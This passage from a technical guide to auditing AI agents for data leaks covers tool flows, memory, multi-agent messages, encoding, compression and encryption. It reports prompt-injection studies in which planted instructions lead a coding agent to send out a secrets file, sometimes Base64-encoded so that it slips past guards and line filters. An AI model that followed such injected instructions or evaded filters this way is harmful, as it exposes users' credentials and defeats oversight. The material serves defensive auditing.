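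Hou and colleagues tested MCP-BiFlow on 32 confirmed vulnerabilities in MCP servers. It found 30, while the best of four existing tools found 11. They then ran it on 15,452 repositories, where it produced 549 groups of suspicious paths in 424 servers. After manual review, they confirmed 118 vulnerable paths in 87 servers and rejected the other 431 candidates.

These results are weak evidence of how often tools leak secrets to the model. Of the 118 confirmed paths, 111 let someone run code on the server, five let someone alter a database query and two let someone redirect a network request. None was simply a secret in a return value. One likely reason is that MCP-BiFlow has no separate label for secrets such as access tokens. The public reports behind the 32 test cases also mostly concern dangerous operations, so the recall of 30 out of 32 doesn't apply to disclosures. An auditor with access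 to the source code could keep the method and add a label for each secret.

An auditor without the source code has to call the tool in ways that produce different kinds of result. For `read_ticket`, this includes calls that fail because of an expired token, a missing ticket or a badly formed number, since error messages often contain details that normal results omit.

### Arguments passed to a second tool

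Data rarely moves directly from one tool to another. In *AgentRaft* (2026), an agent reads a file with one tool, picks out what seems relevant and passes it to a second tool that sends an email. The model can reword, shorten or combine the text on the way. A canary that is intact in the first tool's result may therefore be missing from the second tool's arguments, even though the email still carries the information.

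A secret can pass between tools without appearing in any argument. *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to set up a new project with a configuration file from an old one, and later to publish the project on GitHub. One tool copies the file, which contains a private API key, and a second publishes the folder, making the key public. Adam and colleagues saw this happen with Claude 4.5 Haiku. If the first tool copies the file by name, neither call needs to contain the key, so searching the arguments for the key would not find it.

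The July revision of the Model Context Protocol (2026) makes a similar route more common. The protocol no longer keeps sessions, so a server that needs to remember something between calls creates a *handle*, a short identifier that the agent passes back as an ordinary argument. Suppose `read_ticket` stores ticket 4471 on the server and returns the handle `t-88`. The agent then passes `t-88` to another tool on that server, which emails the ticket. Neither message contains any of the ticket's text, and `t-88` can't be decoded to recover it because only the server can connect the handle to the ticket. To detect the transfer, the auditor has to look at the email.

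### Messages between agents

Some systems divide a task among several agents, which send each other instructions and results. *AgentLeak*, by El Yagoubi and colleagues, tested such systems for leaks on seven channels. Each scenario typically contained 29 private fields, and the task required about three of them. A run counted as leaking on a channel if any of the other fields appeared there.

| Channel | Extent of the test | Leakage |
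|---|---|---|
| Final output | 4,979 runs | 27.2% of runs |
| Messages between agents | 4,979 runs | 68.8% of runs |
| Shared memory | 4,979 runs | 46.7% of runs |
| Tool inputs | 100 scenarios per model | 62% to 86%, depending on the model |
| System logs | 100 scenarios per model | Higher than for tool inputs |
| Tool outputs | One demonstration run per model | One leaked item in each run |
| Files and stored records | Demonstration only | No rate |

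In 2,076 runs, the final output contained no leak but the messages or the memory did. These were 41.7 percent of all runs and about 60 percent of the runs that leaked on any of the three main channels. An auditor who read only the final outputs would have caught about 40 percent of the leaking runs, even with a perfect detector.

Most of these leaks stayed inside the system, and El Yagoubi and colleagues distinguish them from breaches. A scheduling agent that sends a patient's full history to a second agent has shared more than the task needs, but no outsider has seen the history. The leak becomes more serious if the second agent can search the web or a contractor can read the logs.

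The rates also depend heavily on which scenarios are tested. Without an attacker, agents leaked data in their messages to each other in 69.3 percent of runs in the main test, but the rate was between 28 and 35 percent in a smaller sample. The models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old. The finding that final outputs show only part of the leakage is therefore more useful to an auditor than any single percentage.

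A language-model judge made most of these detections. It scored how similar each text was in meaning to the private fields and reported a leak when the score passed a threshold. To set the threshold, a specialist labelled 200 pieces of text, half of them leaks. On this set, a threshold of 0.60 missed 2.8 percent of the leaks and flagged 12.4 percent of the harmless texts, while a threshold of 0.85 missed 21.3 percent and flagged 1.2 percent. El Yagoubi and colleagues chose 0.72, the lowest value they list that kept false alarms below 5 percent.

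They then tested the judge, together with the searches for canaries and structured data, on 1,000 other pieces of text. The combination found 93.4 percent of the leaks and flagged 4.8 percent of the harmless texts. El Yagoubi and colleagues treat their leakage rates as lower bounds because the judge misses some leaks, but false alarms push the rates the other way. If a clean run contains ten pieces of text, and each has an independent 4.8 percent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is

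$$1 - 0.952^{10} \approx 0.39.$$

A second check suggests the problem was much smaller in practice. An expert reviewed 100 of the reported leaks, half of them from internal channels, and confirmed 94. An auditor who uses such a judge should do both checks, since the labelled set measures the leaks the judge misses and the review measures how many of its reports are wrong.

Newer models leak less often, but how a company combines them also matters. *MasDrift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 600 office tasks and measured how often sensitive content reached recipients the user had not authorized, through a tool's arguments or a message between agents. Single agents leaked content in at most 1.2 percent of tasks, and teams made up entirely of GPT-5.6 Sol did so in at most 1.5 percent. When Sol led a three-level hierarchy in which the cheaper GPT-5.4 Nano did the work, the rate rose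 to 32.2 percent, compared with 10 percent when every agent was Nano.

These figures also come from a language model judge. On 141 cases with human labels, the judge found every disclosure, but 22 percent of its reports were false alarms. That error rate is too small to explain a rise from about 1 percent to 32 percent. Testing each model separately would have missed the problem, so an auditor should test the combination that the company uses.

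### Memory read in a later session

Many agents keep notes about a user and read them in later conversations. The simplest design, which *PersistBench* (2026) describes as common, inserts every stored note into the model's context at the start of each session. A summary of ticket 4471 could therefore reach the model weeks later, during a task unrelated to Dana Reyes.

An audit of a single session can't detect this. The auditor should read the memory store directly after the first session, then start a second session with an unrelated task and record what enters the context. The stored notes are usually the model's own summaries, so searching them for the original canary may find nothing. NeuroTaint, the detector from Cai and colleagues, can follow text across sessions.

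Memory can also reveal something that no source contained. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (2026) describes 288 invented cases in which a user mentions related facts in separate sessions, for different purposes. No single session reveals the sensitive connection between them, but an agent that remembers all the sessions can infer it. This happened with all six memory systems in the study. An auditor cannot plant the sensitive statement in a source, because it does not exist until the agent infers it. The auditor has to write down the forbidden conclusion in advance and check whether the agent's answers express it.

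Leakage also depends on the number of sessions. *Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (2026) followed 300 simulated users for 80 sessions each. By the later sessions, agents with memory leaked more than agents without it for every model, and the gap generally grew. But with one model, memory reduced leakage for up to about the first half of the run, so a test of ten or twenty sessions could have suggested that memory protects privacy.

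### Answers, files and links shown to a user

The final answer is the easiest route to inspect, and companies often protect it best. In one test by El Yagoubi and colleagues, a filter on the final output cut its leakage from 48 percent to 1 percent, while leakage through internal messages and memory stayed at 31 percent. The better such a filter works, the less a reviewer can infer about the other routes from a clean final answer.

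Some data reaches the user without passing through the model. A tool result in the Model Context Protocol can carry an `audience` note that marks the content as meant for the user, the model or both. The note is optional and only advises the application, so it does not block access. HexDocs' *MCP Server Data Structures Documentation* describes a software library that splits a result into text for the model and structured data for the screen, and keeps the structured data out of the model's context. An auditor would need to record both the tool's output and the model's context to capture all the data and tell which parts the model had read.

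The user can open a compressed attachment with ordinary software, so the auditor should open it too. When a message contains a link, the user reads the visible text, and the site's operator receives the full address if the user follows the link. The auditor should therefore search the whole address, including the part the application hides on the screen.

### Requests to outside services

A tool can contact an outside service without involving the model. Adam and colleagues give the example of a tool that writes text to a file, as described, but also sends the text's length to a metrics service. The service receives no copy of the text, and no decoder could recover it from the length, but the service's operator still learns something about the file. To find such a flow, an auditor has to record the tool's network traffic or read its code, because the request appears in neither the tool's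 result nor the model's context.

A request can also reach people other than the service's operator. Some online shops turn search queries into permanent public pages, even when no product matches, as Anthropic found in *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance*. If the support agent pasted Dana Reyes's message into such a search box, a stranger could find it later. Auditors should therefore use invented data in any test that reaches the open web. Data can leak even through a service that the company allows its agent to use.

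An agent's request can reveal a secret without containing any sensitive text. *AgentTell* (2026) tests browsing agents in two stages. The agent first sees a secret on one page, then has to choose among options on another page, each corresponding to a possible value of the secret. The operator of the second page sees only the choice. If the secret influenced the choice, the operator can work out what the agent read, even though a search of the traffic would find an ordinary click.

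A single matching choice is weak evidence of a leak, since the agent might prefer that option anyway. *AgentTell* therefore repeats its 100 tasks with different secrets and also allows runs with no secret. If the choices change with the secret, the page is a sink and belongs on the auditor's list, even though no data appears to arrive there.

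## Encoded and compressed data: decoding before matching

Encoded and compressed data are the easiest to recover of the data that a byte-matching detector misses, because decoding and decompressing them need no key. Josefsson (2006) warns in *The Base16, Base32, and Base64 Data Encodings* that encoding makes a password hard to recognise but "does not provide any computational confidentiality".

In August 2025, attackers leaked encoded secrets through malicious versions of Nx, a set of software packages for developers. According to The Hacker News (2025), the packages collected credentials from developers' computers and posted them to public GitHub repositories as a Base64-encoded string. Socket's *Nx npm Packages Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Weaponizing AI CLI Tools* describes how the malware also used AI command-line tools, including Claude and Gemini, to look for sensitive files.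 Anyone who found one of these repositories could decode the string, but a plain text search for a stolen password would have missed it. Encoded secrets also leak by accident. Leon, in *Secret Scanning Encoded and Archived Data*, writes that the makers of the scanner TruffleHog find many secrets in encoded strings and archives.

### Three Base64 forms of one phone number

Base64 takes three bytes at a time, splits their 24 bits into four six-bit pieces, and writes each piece as one of 64 characters. The encoded form of a value therefore depends on where the value starts within a three-byte group.

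Suppose a tool encodes the whole of ticket 4471. Dana Reyes's phone number comes after 24 characters. Because 24 is a multiple of three, the encoded ticket contains `MTIzLTQ1Ni03ODkw`, the same string that the tool would get by encoding the number alone. If her first name were one letter longer or shorter, that string would not appear:

| Start of the ticket | Characters before the number | The number in Base64 |
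|---|---|---|
| `From: Dana Reyes, phone` | 24 | `MTIzLTQ1Ni03ODkw` |
| `From: Diana Reyes, phone` | 25 | `EyMy00NTYtNzg5M` |
| `From: Dan Reyes, phone` | 23 | `xMjMtNDU2LTc4OT` |

The table leaves out characters at the edges of each string that mix bits of the number with bits of the neighbouring text. There are only three alignments, so a detector can search for all three strings. Holmes (2017), in *Searching for Content in Base-64 Strings*, gives a short program that generates them, and VirusTotal's *Text patterns* documents an option in the malware scanner YARA-X that searches for them automatically.

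Ordinary software can still produce Base64 that this search misses. Email programs break Base64 into lines of at most 76 characters, which can cut a pattern in two. A variant for web addresses replaces two of the 64 characters. Holmes points out that text stored with two bytes per character produces different patterns, and a program that encodes the ticket twice would hide all of them.

Decoding the output and then searching for the canary itself handles these variations better. The decoder can drop line breaks, accept both alphabets and run a second time on its own result. It reads characters in groups of four and produces garbage if it starts in the middle of a group, so when the start of the Base64 is unclear, the detector should try all four starting positions. The search for the three strings doesn't depend on finding the start, so it is worth keeping as a second check.

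### Compression leaves no fixed pattern

The most common compression method is DEFLATE, which gzip files and most ZIP archives use. As Deutsch (1996) specifies in *DEFLATE Compressed Data Format Specification version 1.3*, it combines two techniques:

1. It replaces repetitions with pointers. If 3 to 258 bytes repeat something from the previous 32,768 bytes, the compressor can write how far back to go and how many bytes to copy. If a customer quotes an earlier message that contained an access key, the second copy of the key can shrink to a single pointer.
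2. It writes the remaining bytes and the pointers as codes of varying length, with shorter codes for the more common ones. The codes follow each other without gaps, so a code can begin in the middle of a byte.

A canary is unique, so the compressor usually finds little in it to replace with pointers. The variable-length codes are enough to hide it. Here is the phone number before and after DEFLATE, with each byte written as two hexadecimal digits:

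```
before  31 32 33 2D 34 35 36 2D 37 38 39 30
after   33 34 32 D6 35 31 35 D3 35 B7 B0 34 00 00
```

The result is two bytes longer because the twelve characters contain no repetition to compress. Some of the new bytes also stand for digits, but the wrong ones. The compressed number begins with 342 when read as text. A three-bit header shifts every code off the byte boundaries, so each of the first twelve bytes mixes bits from two neighbouring items.

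This example uses the format's built-in code table. For a longer text, the compressor usually builds a new table from the text's characters. The bits for the phone number then depend on the rest of the ticket, and they can start at any of the eight positions within a byte. Three strings cover all the possibilities for Base64, but no short list of patterns could cover them here, so the detector has to decompress the data.

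DEFLATE can also store a block unchanged, which is useful when compression would not shrink the data. A plain search will find a canary in such a block, so a detector with no decompressor could appear to pass a test on compressed data. Before counting a planted leak as compressed, the auditor should check that the canary is no longer readable in the file.

### Encoded leaks that a fixed search missed

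In *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, Singh and Srinivasa (2026) tested how well several defences stop leaks and how reliably a scoring program finds the leaks that get through. Their coding agent worked on small software projects that contained planted instructions. Some instructions told it to send the project's `.env` file, which held a canary, to a web server the agent was allowed to use. Others named a forbidden server or asked for a change to a protected file.

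The researchers ran both servers themselves and saved the requests that arrived. They scored each run from these requests and the final state of the files, without relying on the defences' logs. If a defence approved an upload because the destination was acceptable, its log would show nothing wrong, even if the upload contained the canary.

The larger of the two main experiments had 300 runs. It covered 18 tasks with planted instructions and 12 ordinary ones, each run twice under five sets of defences:

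| Defences | Attacks that did harm | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 of 36 | 24 of 24 |
| Guard that checks tool calls | 6 of 36 | 24 of 24 |
| Sandbox without network access | 0 of 36 | 12 of 24 |
| Guard and sandbox, with approved requests sent from outside the sandbox | 4 of 36 | 24 of 24 |
| The same, plus a search for lines from `.env` | 2 of 36 | 24 of 24 |

The sandbox stopped every leak but also every legitimate upload. Sending approved requests from outside the sandbox restored the uploads but also allowed four leaks, because the guard checked each request's destination but not its contents. The last defence in the table blocked any upload that included a complete line of at least eight characters from the `.env` file.

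In the two runs that got past this line search, the agent sent the canary without the `CANARY_TOKEN=` prefix it had in the file. The agent did not encode or alter the value, and the planted instruction did not tell it to leave out the prefix. A search for the canary alone would have caught both leaks. A pilot with 110 runs did not reveal this weakness because no attack in it got past the line search.

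A separate study of 72 runs included an instruction to encode the whole `.env` file in Base64 and attach it to a status report. Singh and Srinivasa's scoring program, finalized before the runs, searched the saved requests for the canary, the Base64 form of the canary alone and the Base64 form of the complete file. It found five encoded leaks. When the researchers later decoded the attachments, they found the canary in three more.

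They give two reasons why the scoring program could miss such leaks. The canary's own Base64 form may not appear when the canary is encoded as part of a longer text, because of the alignment problem. The Base64 form of the whole file doesn't match if the agent changes the text before encoding it.

Correcting the three misses also changed the verdict on one defence. Decoding showed that both runs with the guard alone had leaked the canary. The scoring program had found no encoded leak in either, so the guard had seemed to work. The line search also let both of its encoded leaks through, because the encoded file contained none of the lines it was searching for.

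Singh and Srinivasa found the same weakness in a follow-up test of SafeAgents, a more elaborate guard that combines a scanner with a language model judge. When approved requests were sent from outside the sandbox, both encoded uploads arrived without going through the judge, and each decoded to the complete `.env` file.

Singh and Srinivasa's experiments were small, using one model with about eight billion parameters and tasks they wrote themselves. They ran each task only twice under each set of defences, with settings that reduce random variation, so the second run adds little independent evidence. Both failures of the line search came from the same task. The result of 2 in 36 therefore shows that the failure can happen, but not how often it would happen elsewhere.

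The same caution applies to the scoring program's recall of five out of eight leaks. Even if all eight had been independent, the Wilson interval would run from 31 to 86 percent. There may also have been more than eight leaks, since the later decoding covered only standard Base64 and the researchers kept at most 64 KiB of each request.

### Decode, search and repeat

An auditor can build the later decoding step into the detector from the start and extend it to other formats:

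1. Find parts of the output that could be encoded or compressed. Gzip data starts with the bytes `1F 8B`, and ZIP archives usually start with the letters `PK`. A gzip file that a tool has encoded in Base64 normally starts with `H4sI`. Base64 and hexadecimal text have no signature of their own, but their limited alphabets make them fairly easy to spot.
2. Decode or decompress each part, up to a size limit.
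3. Search the result for the canary and its pieces, both as it stands and with separators removed.
4. Treat the result as new output and return to step 1. Stop at a fixed depth, or earlier if nothing more decodes.

The fourth step is necessary because compressed data often arrives inside Base64, and the detector can't recognise the gzip data until it has decoded the Base64. Mondoo's *Decoding and Validating Secrets* describes a scanner that can decode either format, but presents this as a way to find secrets "one encoding layer deep". An auditor who uses the scanner should test whether it finds a canary that has been gzipped and then Base64-encoded.

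Gitleaks, an open-source secret scanner, can decode repeatedly, but in version 8.26 the user has to turn this feature on. It decodes percent-encoding (the format used in web addresses), hexadecimal and Base64, but only when the result is printable text, so it would miss a compressed ticket inside Base64 no matter how many layers it decoded. It also ignores hexadecimal strings shorter than 32 characters, so it would not decode the phone number, which is only 24 characters long in hexadecimal.

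Kroll's *Shai-Hulud Returns with Mass Credential Theft* describes an attack that placed stolen secrets in public GitHub repositories under several layers of Base64. Kroll counted more than 18,000 such repositories. A detector that decoded only one layer would still have been matching against Base64.

Searching deeper costs more. Suppose that a detector has six decoders: percent-encoding, hexadecimal, Base64, gzip, zlib (another wrapper for DEFLATE) and ZIP. If it applies all six to an output, then to each result, and then once more, the number of views it has to search is

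$$6 + 6^2 + 6^3 = 6 + 36 + 216 = 258,$$

in addition to the original. A fourth layer would raise the total to 1,554. These are upper limits for a single piece of data, and the real number is usually much lower because most decoders fail immediately. A gzip decoder, for example, rejects anything that lacks the gzip signature. According to the Gitleaks documentation, decoding adds very little to the scanning time.

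But a long output can contain hundreds of encoded strings, and each one starts a new set of views. The detector can save time by skipping results it has already searched. It can also set a higher depth limit for repeated layers of a single format, since ten layers of Base64 require only ten decodings if the detector tries only Base64 at each layer.

With more views, the detector will also find more matches by coincidence. Across 258 views of 100,000 random characters each, a four-character piece of a canary would appear about 1.7 times on average, so a detector searching for pieces that short would constantly raise false alarms. An eight-character piece would have only about a one in eight million chance of appearing.

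### Decompression bombs

A detector that opens every archive can encounter a *decompression bomb*, a small file that expands enough to exhaust the computer's memory or disk. Fifield (2019) explains in *A better zip bomb* that a DEFLATE stream can expand to at most 1,032 times its size, so the traditional bomb contains archives within archives. The best-known example, 42.zip, is about 42 kilobytes. It expands to 0.6 megabytes when a program opens only the outer layer and to 4.5 petabytes when it opens all six.

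Most programs open only the outer layer, so 42.zip doesn't harm them. A detector that decodes repeatedly is much more exposed because it is designed to open nested archives. A depth limit reduces the danger but doesn't remove it. Fifield built a 10-megabyte archive that expands to 281 terabytes in a single layer, by making thousands of file entries share the same compressed data.

The detector therefore needs limits on time and on the total number of bytes it produces from one output. It should count the bytes as it decompresses them, since the size stated in an archive may be false. An auditor can't assume that existing software has such limits. *CVE-2025-66418 & CVE-2025-66471 fixed in urllib3 2.6.0* (Coopersmith, 2025) relays a warning that earlier versions of urllib3, a Python library for web requests, would undo any number of compression steps on one response, which let a malicious server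 tie up the computer making the request. The corrected version stops at five steps, according to Docker's *CVE-2025-66418*.

If the detector reaches a limit, the auditor should record the output as not fully examined. Counting it as clean would give the best results to the outputs the detector searched least.

### Data split over several calls

An agent may send a long text in several calls, for instance because a tool accepts only short messages. Searching each call separately can fail even when the format is familiar. Suppose the agent sends the Base64 form of the phone number in two parts, `MTIzLT` and `Q1Ni03ODkw`. The first part decodes to `123-`, but the second decodes to `CSb` and some unprintable bytes because the cut split a group of four characters. Trying other starting positions recovers `6-7890` from the second part, but the digits 4 and 5 are still missing.

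Compressed data is harder to recover from separate parts. The second half of a DEFLATE stream may depend on a code table and earlier text in the first half, so a decompressor often can't read the second half alone.

The auditor should search each message separately, then join the messages sent to the same destination, in the order the agent sent them, and search again. Each message may have its own JSON wrapper, so the detector has to extract the contents before joining them. Timestamps or page numbers will often give the right order. Trying every order is rarely practical, since even ten parts can be arranged in 3,628,800 ways.

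Joining the parts can still fail if the agent mixes them with other text or sends them to different places. Singh and Srinivasa list split transfers among the leaks that their search for the canary could miss.

### Custom formats

A detector can only undo the formats it has decoders for. A company may have its own binary format for support tickets, and a dishonest tool can use a substitution its author made up. With the format's documentation or the tool's source code, the auditor can write the missing decoder. Without either, the auditor can only report that the output contained data that no decoder could open. Measuring entropy can help find such data, but it can't reveal what the data contains.

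When the model does the encoding, researchers can also look for signs of it inside the model. *MIRAGE* (2026) describes two detectors that do this. One detects a burst of internal activity while the model encodes a secret in its own answer. The other checks the model's state at the end of its input, before it starts to write, for signs that it is about to call a tool to encode the secret. In 38 of the 126 test scenarios, the attacker asked the model to write out the encoded secret, and in 43 the attacker asked it to call a tool to encode it.

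This approach could in principle work for a format that the auditor has never seen, since it doesn't involve decoding the output. But it requires access to the model's internal activity, which companies that rent out their models online rarely provide. It would also miss a tool that encodes data without leaving any sign in the model's internal activity.

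## Encrypted data: what can be seen without the key

Without the key, well-encrypted data (the *ciphertext*) gives no usable evidence of the original (the *plaintext*). An auditor can still learn something from its length, timing and destination, and can sometimes record the data before the tool encrypts it.

### Why a search for the canary fails

Suppose a tool encrypts Dana Reyes's phone number by adding a secret random digit to each of its ten digits and keeping only the last digit of each sum. The auditor sees the result, 5830219476. Here are two keys that would produce it:

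| Key | Phone number |
|---|---|
| 4606752686 | 123-456-7890 |
| 3815769333 | 202-555-0143 |

Every other ten-digit number also has a key that would decrypt the ciphertext to it, so the ciphertext is no better evidence for Dana Reyes's number than for any other.

This is a decimal version of the one-time pad, which needs a key as long as the data. Everyday encryption uses much shorter keys, so in principle someone could try them all, but it would take far too long. Its guarantee therefore concerns what is feasible. Goldreich, in *Foundations of Cryptography*, calls this guarantee *semantic security*: whatever anyone can feasibly work out from the ciphertext, they could have worked out from the plaintext's length alone. Write $x$ for the plaintext, $|x|$ for its length, $E(x)$ for the ciphertext, $h(x)$ for anything the observer already knows and $f(x)$ for what the observer wants to find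 out. For every efficient program $A$ that reads the ciphertext, there is another efficient program $A'$ that doesn't, such that

$$\Pr[A(E(x), |x|, h(x)) = f(x)] < \Pr[A'(|x|, h(x)) = f(x)] + \varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is negligibly small. In an audit, $f(x)$ could be the answer to "does $x$ contain the canary?" A detector that reads the ciphertext can then do no better, for practical purposes, than one that knows only how long the message was.

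Goldreich proves that this is equivalent to *ciphertext indistinguishability*. Given two plaintexts of the same length and an encryption of one of them, nobody without the key can feasibly tell which one was encrypted. This holds even when the observer knows both plaintexts, as an auditor who planted the canary would.

Encryption also has to be randomised to meet this standard, so encrypting the same canary twice gives two different results. An auditor who finds a public encryption key in a tool's code can encrypt the canary with it, but the result won't match what the tool sent.

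### What stays visible

Encryption hides what a message says but leaves several other facts in view:

| Visible fact | Example from an audit of `read_ticket` | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Something left | The tool sent a message while fetching ticket 4471 | Whether the message depended on the ticket |
| Length | The message was 45 bytes long | Which plaintext of that length it held |
| Timing | It left just after the tool read the ticket | Whether the tool sends one after every call |
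| Destination | It went to a server that isn't the help desk's | Who else can read it there |
| Random appearance | The bytes show no pattern | Whether they are encrypted, compressed or just random |

The destination is often the most useful information visible without the key. Gopalakrishna (2026) points out in *Connection Escrow* that encryption can't hide the address of a connection, because the operating system needs it to route the data. If `read_ticket` has no reason to contact any server except the help desk's, a connection to another server is a finding, whatever the message contained.

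The length of an encrypted message can support a suspicion that it contains leaked data. One common encryption method adds 28 bytes to whatever it encrypts, so a 45-byte message encrypted this way would hold 17 bytes, the length of the access key in ticket 4471. But many harmless strings are also 17 bytes long, and a program can pad its messages to hide their true length.

### Measuring how random data looks

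Many detectors look for encrypted data by estimating its *entropy*, a measure of how evenly spread its byte values are. If $f_i$ is the share of bytes in the sample that have the value $i$, the usual estimate is

$$\hat H = -\sum_{i=0}^{255} f_i \log_2 f_i,$$

leaving out values that don't occur. The result runs from 0 bits per byte, when all the bytes are the same, to 8, when all 256 values are equally common.

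The phone number `123-456-7890` has twelve characters. Ten digits appear once each, and the hyphen appears twice, so

$$\hat H = 10 \times \tfrac{1}{12}\log_2 12 + \tfrac{2}{12}\log_2 6 \approx 2.99 + 0.43 = 3.42.$$

A twelve-byte sample can score at most $\log_2 12$, or 3.58, which it reaches when all its bytes are different. The plain phone number is already close to that maximum, so encrypting it without adding bytes could raise the score by at most 0.16.

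In general, a sample of $n$ bytes can't score above $\log_2 n$, because it can't contain more than $n$ different values. A 64-byte sample can never score above 6 bits per byte. Even random bytes usually fall below the limit, because some values repeat by chance:

| Sample size | Highest possible score | Average score of random bytes |
|---|---|---|
| 12 bytes | 3.58 | 3.54 |
| 64 bytes | 6.00 | 5.77 |
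| 512 bytes | 8.00 | 7.59 |
| 2,048 bytes | 8.00 | 7.91 |
| 8,192 bytes | 8.00 | 7.98 |

A detector that flags data with entropy above 7.5 bits per byte might work well on large files, but it will never flag a 45-byte encrypted access key, because the measured entropy of 45 bytes can be at most 5.49. *Fingerprinting Cryptographic Protocols with Key Exchange using an Entropy Measure* (2017) estimates that a reasonable measurement needs around 2,000 bytes.

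Statistical formulas can correct for small samples, but according to the same paper a large error remains when the sample has about as many bytes as there are possible values, or fewer. *Measuring Privacy Leakage for IDS Rules* (2013) notes that for encrypted data the error is predictable enough to subtract, but that this makes sense only if one already knows the data are encrypted. Auditors usually can't make this correction, because they run the test to find out whether the data are encrypted.

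Encoding also lowers the entropy that a detector measures. Base64 uses only 64 characters, so even a megabyte of encrypted data in Base64 scores no more than about 6 bits per byte, and hexadecimal scores no more than 4. A detector should therefore decode data before measuring it.

For short samples, a simpler and sometimes more useful check is whether the decoded bytes are all printable characters. If they are, the data is probably text, because twelve random bytes would all be printable only about seven times in a million. The check can separate text from random-looking data, but not encrypted data from compressed data.

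### Compressed data looks almost the same

A compressor shortens data by removing its patterns, so the better it compresses, the more random the output looks. *Reliable Detection of Compressed and Encrypted Data* (De Gaspari, Hitaj and colleagues, 2021) measured the entropy of 2,048-byte fragments in several common formats. The entropy ranges of ZIP and RAR archives, JPEG images and MP3 recordings all overlapped with that of encrypted data. PNG was the only format whose range did not overlap.

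A Word document often looks encrypted too because, as *Intermittent File Encryption in Ransomware* (2025) explains, the DOCX format is essentially a ZIP archive.

De Gaspari and colleagues then trained a neural network to tell the two kinds of data apart by how often each byte value occurs in a fragment. The network uses the whole distribution, which an entropy estimate reduces to one number.

| Fragment size | Most compressed formats | xz |
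|---|---|---|
| 512 bytes | About 82% correct | About 50% |
| 2,048 bytes | Over 90% | About 50% |
| 8,192 bytes | About 92% | About 70% |

At the two smaller sizes, the network did about as well on xz, a format that compresses especially well, as random guessing, which would be right half the time. De Gaspari and colleagues left xz out of the combined figures, which would otherwise be lower. Elsewhere in the paper, they give a higher figure for 512-byte fragments, 86 percent. They tested nothing smaller than 512 bytes, and many of the strings an auditor wants to check, such as keys and tokens, are much shorter.

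De Gaspari and colleagues designed their neural network classifier for fragments whose headers are missing. An auditor who has the complete output can try to decompress it, which is more reliable than using a classifier and also makes the contents searchable. A classifier is mainly useful for incomplete data and data that no decoder can open. The researchers advise against blocking anything automatically based on any one such test.

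Even a perfect classifier would show only that the data was encrypted. It couldn't show that the plaintext came from the source under audit.

### When most alarms are false

Suppose one output in 10,000 contains an encrypted leak, and a detector catches 99 percent of these leaks and raises a false alarm on 2 percent of harmless outputs. A million outputs contain 100 leaks, and the detector catches 99 of them. It also flags 19,998 of the 999,900 harmless outputs. Only 99 of its 20,097 alarms are real, or about 1 in 200.

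With $\pi$ for the share of outputs that leak, $r$ for recall and $f$ for the false-alarm rate, the chance that an alarm is real is

$$P(\text{leak} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi)f}.$$

The false-alarm rate would have to fall from 2 percent to about 0.01 percent for half of the alarms to be real. Better recall would hardly help, since the detector already catches nearly every leak.

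That is hard to achieve because so much ordinary content looks random. Common examples in the output of an agent's tools include:

- signed links, which contain a long code that lets the holder download a private file for a limited time;
- session tokens, the random strings that a website issues to recognise a logged-in user;
- images, which nearly always use compression.

It's safer for an auditor to check what each of these is than to have the detector ignore them all, because the detector would then miss a leak hidden in the same place. The auditor can open the image, compare the token with those the website issued, and use the storage service to check whether the link's signature is valid.

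Combining the alarm with another visible fact, such as the message's destination, can also help. If the auditor looks only at messages to unexpected destinations, and one in 50 of those contains a leak, about half of the alarms would be real at the same recall and false-alarm rate.

### Encrypted connections and encrypted payloads

Most tools send data over HTTPS, which uses the TLS protocol to encrypt the connection between the tool and the server. An auditor who controls the test machine can remove this layer with an *inspecting proxy*. The auditor sets the machine to trust the proxy's certificate, so the tool opens its encrypted connection to the proxy. The proxy decrypts the request, records it and sends it on to the server over a second encrypted connection.

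A tool can also encrypt the data itself, the *payload*, before sending it. The payload is then still encrypted after the proxy removes the TLS layer. If `read_ticket` encrypts the phone number and puts the result in a field called `data`, the proxy can record the server's address and the field's name and length, but not the phone number.

Pourali, Samarasinghe and Mannan (2022), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, tested 12,598 popular Android apps and found 2,887 that applied their own encryption to data they sent or stored. Of these, 1,719 sent at least one kind of device information only in this encrypted form, so an inspecting proxy alone would have missed it. A popular Indian news app, for example, encrypted the user's contact list before sending it to its servers over HTTPS.

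Sometimes an auditor can decrypt the payload because the developer made a mistake. Pourali and colleagues found encryption keys written into 414 apps. Citizen Lab's *WireWatch* (2025) found that many popular Chinese apps use broken encryption of their own design instead of TLS. According to the security news site CyberInsider, an eavesdropper could decrypt the traffic of eight of the nine major protocol families in that study. An auditor should therefore search a tool's files for keys before giving up on its ciphertext. This won't always work, because some tools do what the news app did. It generated a new random key and sent it along encrypted with a public key, and only the company had the matching private key.

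### What ShieldNet detects with and without decryption

*ShieldNet* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how much an inspecting proxy helps. The system looks for MCP tools with hidden malicious code. These tools return the normal result, so nothing in the agent's messages looks wrong, but they also do something else over the network, such as sending out data.

ShieldNet records the network packets during each tool call, and a proxy decrypts the HTTPS requests. ShieldNet turns both into a chronological list of events, and a small language model trained on such lists decides whether the call was malicious. ShieldNet also blocks QUIC, a newer protocol used by some programs, because it would bypass the proxy.

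The researchers added 29 kinds of attack to tools from 139 real MCP servers. They then removed the decryption step to see how the results changed:

| Version | Harmless tools flagged | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 2.3% | 0.987 |
| Without decryption | 89.7% | 0.551 |

*Balanced accuracy* is the average of the share of malicious tools that the system catches and the share of harmless tools that it clears. A system that flags everything scores 0.5. The version without decryption scored 0.551 but cleared only 10.3 percent of the harmless tools, so it must have caught about 99.9 percent of the malicious ones by flagging almost everything. Yuan and colleagues explain that agents constantly make encrypted requests to model providers and other services, and that without decryption these look the same as stolen data being sent out.

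A more common measure, the F1 score, fell only from 0.998 to 0.977. But about 95 percent of the test cases were malicious, so a detector could get a high F1 score by flagging everything. Malicious tools are presumably much rarer in practice. If one tool in 10,000 were malicious, fewer than 1 in 200 of the complete system's alarms would be real.

The complete ShieldNet system did well on most kinds of attack, including those that encrypted the data they sent. It recognised these from the pattern of traffic, since the proxy could not have read an encrypted payload. An auditor could use a system like this to choose which tools to investigate, but would need other evidence to show what a tool had sent.

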